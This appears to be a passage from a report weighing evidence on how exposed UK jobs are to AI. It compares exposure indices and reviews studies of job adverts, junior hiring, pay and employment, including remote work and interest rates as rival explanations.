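Later estimates support the DfE's finding that London is the most exposed part of the UK. Dwan-O'Reilly put 46 per cent of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, in occupations with some exposure on the ILO's index, compared with 38 per cent across the UK. Dwan-O'Reilly counted people by where they work and the DfE by where they live, so London's lead doesn't depend on how commuters are counted. The order of industries differed slightly, with information and communication the most exposed in London, at 77 per cent of its workers, while the DfE had put finance and insurance first for the UK.

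The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, produced a much larger estimate. In 2026 Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues reported for the OECD that the share of workers highly exposed to generative AI ranged from about 16 per cent in some regions to more than 70 per cent in others. HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market* put Greater London's share at 77 per cent, the highest of any region compared.

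Barreto and colleagues took these estimates from the OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024*, which rated tasks against ChatGPT 3.5 and used UK data for 2023. It classed an occupation as "highly exposed" if generative AI could help people do at least half its tasks in half the time, now or in the near future. A job could easily meet that test and still need the person who does it, but City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* presented the figure as a measure of jobs under threat.

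London's workforce is the same in both estimates; the definitions of exposure are not. The shares in circulation for the UK and its capital differ so much for the same reason:

| Source | What counts as exposed | Share of workers or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, cited by the UK government | Abilities required for the job closely match AI applications | UK 67%, usually rounded to 70% |
| ILO index, applied by Dwan-O'Reilly | Any of four levels of potential for automating tasks | UK 38%, London 46% |
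| OECD | AI could help do at least half of tasks in half the time | Greater London 77% |
| GAISI, in *Nine Raters, One Index* | Score above 0.5 | Britain under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model |

Each row is correct under its own definition, but the OECD's 77 per cent for London and the ILO-based 38 per cent for the UK differ mostly because they use different definitions of exposure. They don't show that Londoners are twice as exposed as the country as a whole. The fair comparison is 46 per cent for London with 38 per cent for the UK, a modest gap that agrees with the DfE's finding that exposure differs much less between regions than between occupations.

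### Who uses AI, and how much it helps

Indices can agree with one another and all be wrong. The UK government warned that the indices lacked validation and said that further work was needed on how well they predict what happens in the labour market. One modest test is whether people in exposed jobs use AI more.

British survey data on AI use agree with the ranking. In the Skills and Employment Survey, the share of workers who said they used software with artificial intelligence rose from 18 per cent in the last quarter of 2023 to 25 per cent in the first half of 2024. *Nine Raters, One Index* divides these workers into fifths by exposure and adjusts for age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. After adjustment, reported use rose from 31 to 47 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. In the least exposed fifth it went from 9 to 7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from no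 change. The researchers sorted jobs by GAISI rather than the DfE's scores, so the results support the DfE's ranking only indirectly, through the correlation between the two.

Some of the pattern reflects work done on computers. The researchers compared workers in the same broad class of occupation whose jobs were one interquartile range apart, which is the distance between the job a quarter of the way up the ranking and the job three quarters of the way up. The worker in the more exposed job was about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI. The gap shrank to 15 points when the researchers adjusted for the other digital tools each worker used. It shrank by a similar amount when they instead adjusted for nine existing indices, including both by Felten and colleagues. The existing indices therefore contain part of the same information about who uses AI, though the test doesn't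 show how well the DfE's scores would predict use on their own.

Workers' answers may also be a little circular, because someone who has read that AI is transforming their profession may be more likely to call a piece of software AI. Records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, avoid that problem, and they too show more use for the tasks that GAISI rates as more exposed. But they cover the users of only one assistant and do not show which jobs those users hold. The survey is also getting old. According to research by Bick and colleagues, 36 per cent of UK workers were using generative AI at work by early 2026.

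People can use AI without benefiting from it. The indices only estimate the benefit, but a pilot by the government's AI Security Institute, reported in *AI and the future of work* (2026), tested it directly. Researchers recruited 500 people online, gave them four simulated work tasks, and randomly assigned them to work with or without a large language model released in early 2025. Those with AI scored 25 per cent higher on quality and earned 61 per cent more points per minute, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

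The averages conceal very different results for the four tasks:

| Task | Effect of having AI |
|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | Quality up 22%; no significant change in time |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices or equipment | Quality up 23%; no significant change in time |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No significant effect |
| Interpreting information for others | Time down 42%, points per minute up 102%; no significant change in quality |

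The last task was the only one on which AI cut the time taken by at least a quarter, as GAISI's definition of exposure requires. On two others, people using AI took about as long but did better work, which a measure based on time would not capture. The study had only 500 participants and the AI Security Institute called its results preliminary, so AI may still have an effect on planning even though the study found none. AI systems marked all the answers. Human graders also marked a sample, and they agreed with the AI systems least on planning.

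The pilot doesn't show whether accountants are more exposed than roofers. The Institute deliberately chose activities common to as many jobs as possible, and all four occur in all 412 occupations in the UK's current classification. Testing the DfE's ranking would require tasks that some jobs involve and others don't. The pilot also didn't test whether AI could replace workers, since a person did the work in both groups. The Institute plans to add more activities and to give the same tasks to AI agents working with minimal human input, which would come closer to showing which tasks AI could do without the worker.

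## What UK job adverts, pay and employment have shown since

Most research on whether exposed jobs have suffered makes the same comparison. Economists sort occupations by exposure and check whether the more exposed ones did worse than the less exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, compared with how the two groups stood before. In its simplest form, they estimate

$$y_{ot} = \beta\,(E_o \times Post_t) + \alpha_o + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

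where *y*<sub>ot</sub> is the outcome for occupation *o* at time *t* (often the logarithm of its number of job adverts), *E*<sub>o</sub> is its exposure, and *Post*<sub>t</sub> is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. The term α<sub>o</sub> absorbs permanent differences between occupations, δ<sub>t</sub> absorbs changes common to all of them, and ε<sub>ot</sub> is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β, the extra change in the more exposed occupations. If adverts fell by 30 per cent for accountants and 20 per cent for roofers, β would reflect only the difference between them.

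β measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. That fails if exposed occupations were already on a different course, or if something else hit office work harder at about the same time. Even a sound estimate of β can't show whether AI reduced the total number of jobs, because δ<sub>t</sub> removes any change that all occupations share. And exposure is not adoption, so a firm full of exposed jobs may hardly use AI.

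Few of these studies use the DfE's scores. Most use later indices of how much time a language model could save on a job's tasks.

### Job adverts

An exception is *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that compared the DfE's own AIOE scores with Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts of new online adverts. Adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. So hiring later weakened most in the jobs ranked as most exposed in 2023. Egan presented this as a correlation, since the same jobs may be more sensitive to a slowing economy. The starting point also affects the comparison, because vacancies peaked in 2022 and occupations that had over-hired during the boom had further to fall.

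Other comparisons gave similar results. A Bloomberg analysis in Carrier Management (2026) put the fall since 2022 at 37 per cent for jobs that AI was likely to affect and 26 per cent for the rest. The UK government's January assessment cited McKinsey's figures of 38 per cent for highly exposed occupations and 21 per cent for those with low exposure.

In *Canaries in the column?*, also on the Bank's blog, Schlicht (2026) combined several exposure indices, including both scores the DfE used. Across 26 broad occupational groups, the correlation between exposure and growth in adverts was −0.70. Adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed third of groups, 10 per cent in the middle third and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service (down 23 per cent) and administrative work (down 22 per cent) fell most. These falls look smaller than Egan's partly because Schlicht used year-on-year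 growth rather than measuring from the 2022 peak. Egan, Schlicht and Bloomberg all used ONS advert data, so their agreement is more informative about the various exposure measures than about the labour market.

The DfE's ranking of industries matches the vacancy data less well. When Schlicht averaged exposure across each industry's workforce, much as the DfE had done, the correlation with vacancy growth was about zero (+0.08). Schlicht attributed this to industries mixing very different jobs, and noted that vacancies fell sharply in finance, where highly exposed occupations make up 84 per cent of employment. That explanation is reasonable, but an industry's average exposure was still a poor guide to its hiring.

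The gap between exposed and other jobs is also older than ChatGPT. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that for every UK job posting in 2012, there were 2.27 in 2025 in the least exposed quarter of occupations and 0.98 in the most exposed quarter. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so it can't be the main cause of growth over the whole period.

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found a clearer break at ChatGPT's release. According to a UK government summary of the December 2025 version of his study, postings fell by 3.9 per cent for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. The effect became statistically significant about seven months after the release and then grew, but postings were back at their original level after about 20 months. The fall was in high-salary occupations, with no significant change in low-salary ones.

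Klein Teeselink also compared firms, scoring each by the average exposure of its staff's occupations. According to PoliticsHome, highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average and junior posts by 5.8 per cent. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* gives 4.5 per cent as the result for "maximally exposed" firms 18 months after ChatGPT. If that is right, the effect on a typical office employer would be smaller. The same article reports the worst effects in London, which fits the DfE's regional ranking.

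In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink said that exposed and less exposed firms had behaved very similarly before ChatGPT, as the comparison requires. But Klein Teeselink did not conclude that AI was doing the missing workers' jobs. Firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years may stop hiring before they have automated anything. A recovery within 20 months would fit such a pause better than permanent replacement by a technology that kept improving.

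A larger study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey covered 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent for occupations with many exposed tasks. Klein Teeselink told Singh that salaries rose in jobs where AI could do the easy tasks, relative to equally exposed jobs where it could do the expert ones. When AI does the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for the work that remains. The DfE's score can't distinguish between these two kinds of job.

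### The same jobs can be done from home

*Nine Raters, One Index*, the study that introduced GAISI, contains the most detailed test on UK adverts, and its results give much less support to an AI explanation. The researchers used ONS data on adverts by occupation, local authority and quarter, with the third quarter of 2022 as the baseline. They compared occupations within the same broad class, such as one kind of professional with another, so their estimates don't test the DfE's widest contrast, between professionals and manual workers.

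Each figure below is the change for an occupation one interquartile range higher in exposure. A change of −0.147 log points is a fall of about 14 per cent.

| Outcome in *Nine Raters, One Index* | Change in log points |
|---|---|
| Live adverts, 2023 to mid-2025 | −0.175 |
| New postings, 2023 to mid-2025 | −0.147 |
| New postings, 2023 to mid-2026 | −0.128 |
| New postings, by broad period | −0.137 |
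| New postings, by broad period, allowing for teleworkability | +0.094 (standard error 0.069) |

The first four estimates are negative whichever of the nine language models rated the tasks. But new postings for the two groups of occupations had not moved in parallel before ChatGPT. In 2017–19, postings for the more exposed occupations were 0.24 to 0.31 log points higher, relative to the others, than they were just before ChatGPT. That difference had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020. Relative postings for exposed occupations therefore fell more before ChatGPT existed than they have since.

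The last row of the table most weakens the evidence for a negative link between exposure and postings. The link vanished when the researchers let teleworkable occupations, those that can be done from home, follow their own path over time. They measured teleworkability by the share of an occupation's full-time workers who mainly worked from home in 2021–22. The pooled estimate became positive, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Seven of the nine models gave significantly positive results and the other two gave slightly negative ones, so a researcher who had used only one model could have reported a positive or a negative link.

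This doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Exposure and teleworkability have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, and 0.82 squared is about 0.67, so teleworkability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure. The estimate has to rely on the remaining third, which comes from jobs that are more or less exposed than their teleworkability would predict. Controlling for teleworkability might also remove some of any real AI effect, because jobs that consist of working with text and data on a screen can be done from home and can also be partly done by a language model. The researchers concluded only that their design could not attribute the fall to AI.

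Remote work is a serious rival explanation because it could plausibly reduce hiring, at least of beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning. A firm that hires trainees partly because they will become experienced workers then has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

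When analysed separately, AI exposure and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after 2022. In the comparison of occupations within states or nations, analysing them together reduced the effect of one standard deviation of AI exposure from −1.34 to −0.41 percentage points, but reduced the effect of remote work only from −1.69 to −1.42. Firms that had offered remote work in 2021–22 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms that had a similar mix of jobs but had not offered it.

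The UK is a partial exception. It was the only one of the four countries where AI exposure still had a significant effect on the junior share of hires (−0.92 percentage points) after accounting for remote work. This result held when Lambert and Schindler compared occupations but not when they compared firms, so it is weak evidence that Britain is different.

Their UK data show how far hiring has tilted towards experienced workers, whatever the cause:

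| UK hires per month | 2017–19 | 2023–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 140,269 | 108,663 | −22.5% |
| Junior | 99,244 | 77,580 | −21.8% |
| Senior | 137,152 | 158,078 | +15.3% |

The counts come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, which probably cover office workers better than builders or cleaners.

Lambert and Schindler's test may have favoured remote work over AI as an explanation. They measured remote work from what employers offered in adverts, but measured AI from predictions about tasks. When two possible causes are closely related, a statistical test tends to attribute the effect to the better-measured one. They simulated this problem and found that random error in the AI index was very unlikely to explain their result. The simulation could not cover systematic error in the index, and they had no record of which firms had adopted AI. Their results also concern the balance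 between junior and senior hires, so their method would have missed any effect of AI that reduced hiring equally at every level.

### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence for an AI effect on beginners comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

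The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13 and then 16 per cent, were adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19 per cent figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment. On that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they control for remote work, partly using data supplied by Lambert and Schindler. One study tracks the number of young people in work and the other tracks the junior share of new hires, so the two don't quite contradict each other. But their findings differ on how much of young workers' difficulty is due to AI, and neither study settles the question. The American gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger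 in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

Their most useful evidence is that the declines were in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly work alongside it. Remote work does not obviously explain this difference. The difference also supports the DfE's warning that its ranking did not separate jobs AI would aid from jobs it would replace.

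### Interest rates and the cost of staff

Interest rates are another possible explanation. The UK government cited researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, who argue that US monetary tightening from early 2022 may explain the weakness in exposed jobs better than AI does. The tightening began before the public had generative AI tools, and it most affected information, finance and professional services, which are also highly exposed to AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers remained after they controlled for sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. None of the UK studies above includes a comparable test, and the American one is only a partial substitute.

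British employers have also faced higher national insurance contributions (a payroll tax) and large rises in the minimum wage. These explain weak hiring overall well, but they are worse at explaining why exposed jobs fell further, because a minimum wage matters most in low-paid work, where exposure is mostly low. According to the UK government, hospitality accounted for 53 per cent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, and the DfE had put accommodation and food among the least exposed industries. Staff costs may therefore have hidden part of the difference between exposed and other jobs. They could still have hurt junior office workers, whose pay is closer to the minimum than their managers'.

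### Pay

The pay advantage of exposed occupations has shrunk. *Nine Raters, One Index* followed the hourly pay of 279,709 employees from 2017 to early 2026, adjusting for age, sex, education and country of birth. After 2022, the pay gap between occupations one interquartile range apart in exposure was 0.020 log points narrower, or about 2 per cent of hourly pay. The result was almost the same for all nine models.

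The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole change to AI. The gap was about 0.03 log points wider in 2017 and 2018 than in 2022, so it had begun to narrow before ChatGPT. It barely moved in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Compared with 2022, it was 0.017 log points narrower in 2024, 0.037 in 2025 and 0.046 in early 2026. Narrowing from 2024 is consistent with a technology that took time to spread, but equally consistent with several years of minimum wage rises, which narrow the gap by raising pay at the bottom.

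Klein Teeselink told Singh that salaries had fallen in exposed UK firms and occupations relative to others. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment in the American payrolls came through employment, not base pay.

### Employment

Until recently, occupations the DfE ranked as highly exposed to AI made up a growing share of British employment. *Nine Raters, One Index* finds that the average worker's job rose by 4.5 percentile points in the exposure ranking between 2017 and 2023–24. Almost all of this rise came from growth in the more exposed occupations; the tasks within each job hardly changed.

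Employment in the UK's digital sector fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, and the number of 16- to 24-year-olds in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in one year. The UK government reported both figures but warned against attributing them to AI. Programming firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and figures for one age group in one industry can vary a lot from year to year.

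Few employers say they have cut jobs because of AI. Egan cites an official survey in which 23 per cent of firms used AI and 4 per cent of those had cut their workforce because of it, which comes to about 1 per cent of all firms. Of the firms planning to adopt AI, 7 per cent expected to make cuts. Such surveys may miss cases where managers leave a post unfilled, and AI use has since grown. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, found that over half of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed in early 2026 were using AI, up from about a third in 2025. Most relied on generic tools such as ChatGPT, and the researchers expect more restructuring as firms build AI into their own systems.

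By late June 2026, 9.4 per cent of UK postings on the jobs site Indeed mentioned AI, up from about 2 per cent in 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. Hiring was falling across much of knowledge work at the same time. In August, British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* concluded that the predicted effects of AI had not yet appeared as a large-scale change in the UK workforce.

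Danish researchers can avoid the weakness of exposure scores because they know who actually uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for either workers or workplaces, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. This is strong evidence against rapid replacement of workers where firms adopt AI, but weaker evidence about firms that stop recruiting because they expect AI to do more later, a possibility Klein Teeselink raised.

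The UK government takes a similar view. On 16 November 2026, Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, wrote in answer to a parliamentary question about AI and entry-level jobs that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", though the government was monitoring for the trends it expected. The surveys and the Danish results support that statement, but it does not fully answer the question, because employers can stop hiring for entry-level jobs without replacing anyone. In the American data, most of the fall among young workers came from reduced hiring. Western also pointed to the government's new AI Economics Institute, which received £23 million in the 2026 Budget to study AI's economic effects and help ministers respond to labour market shocks.
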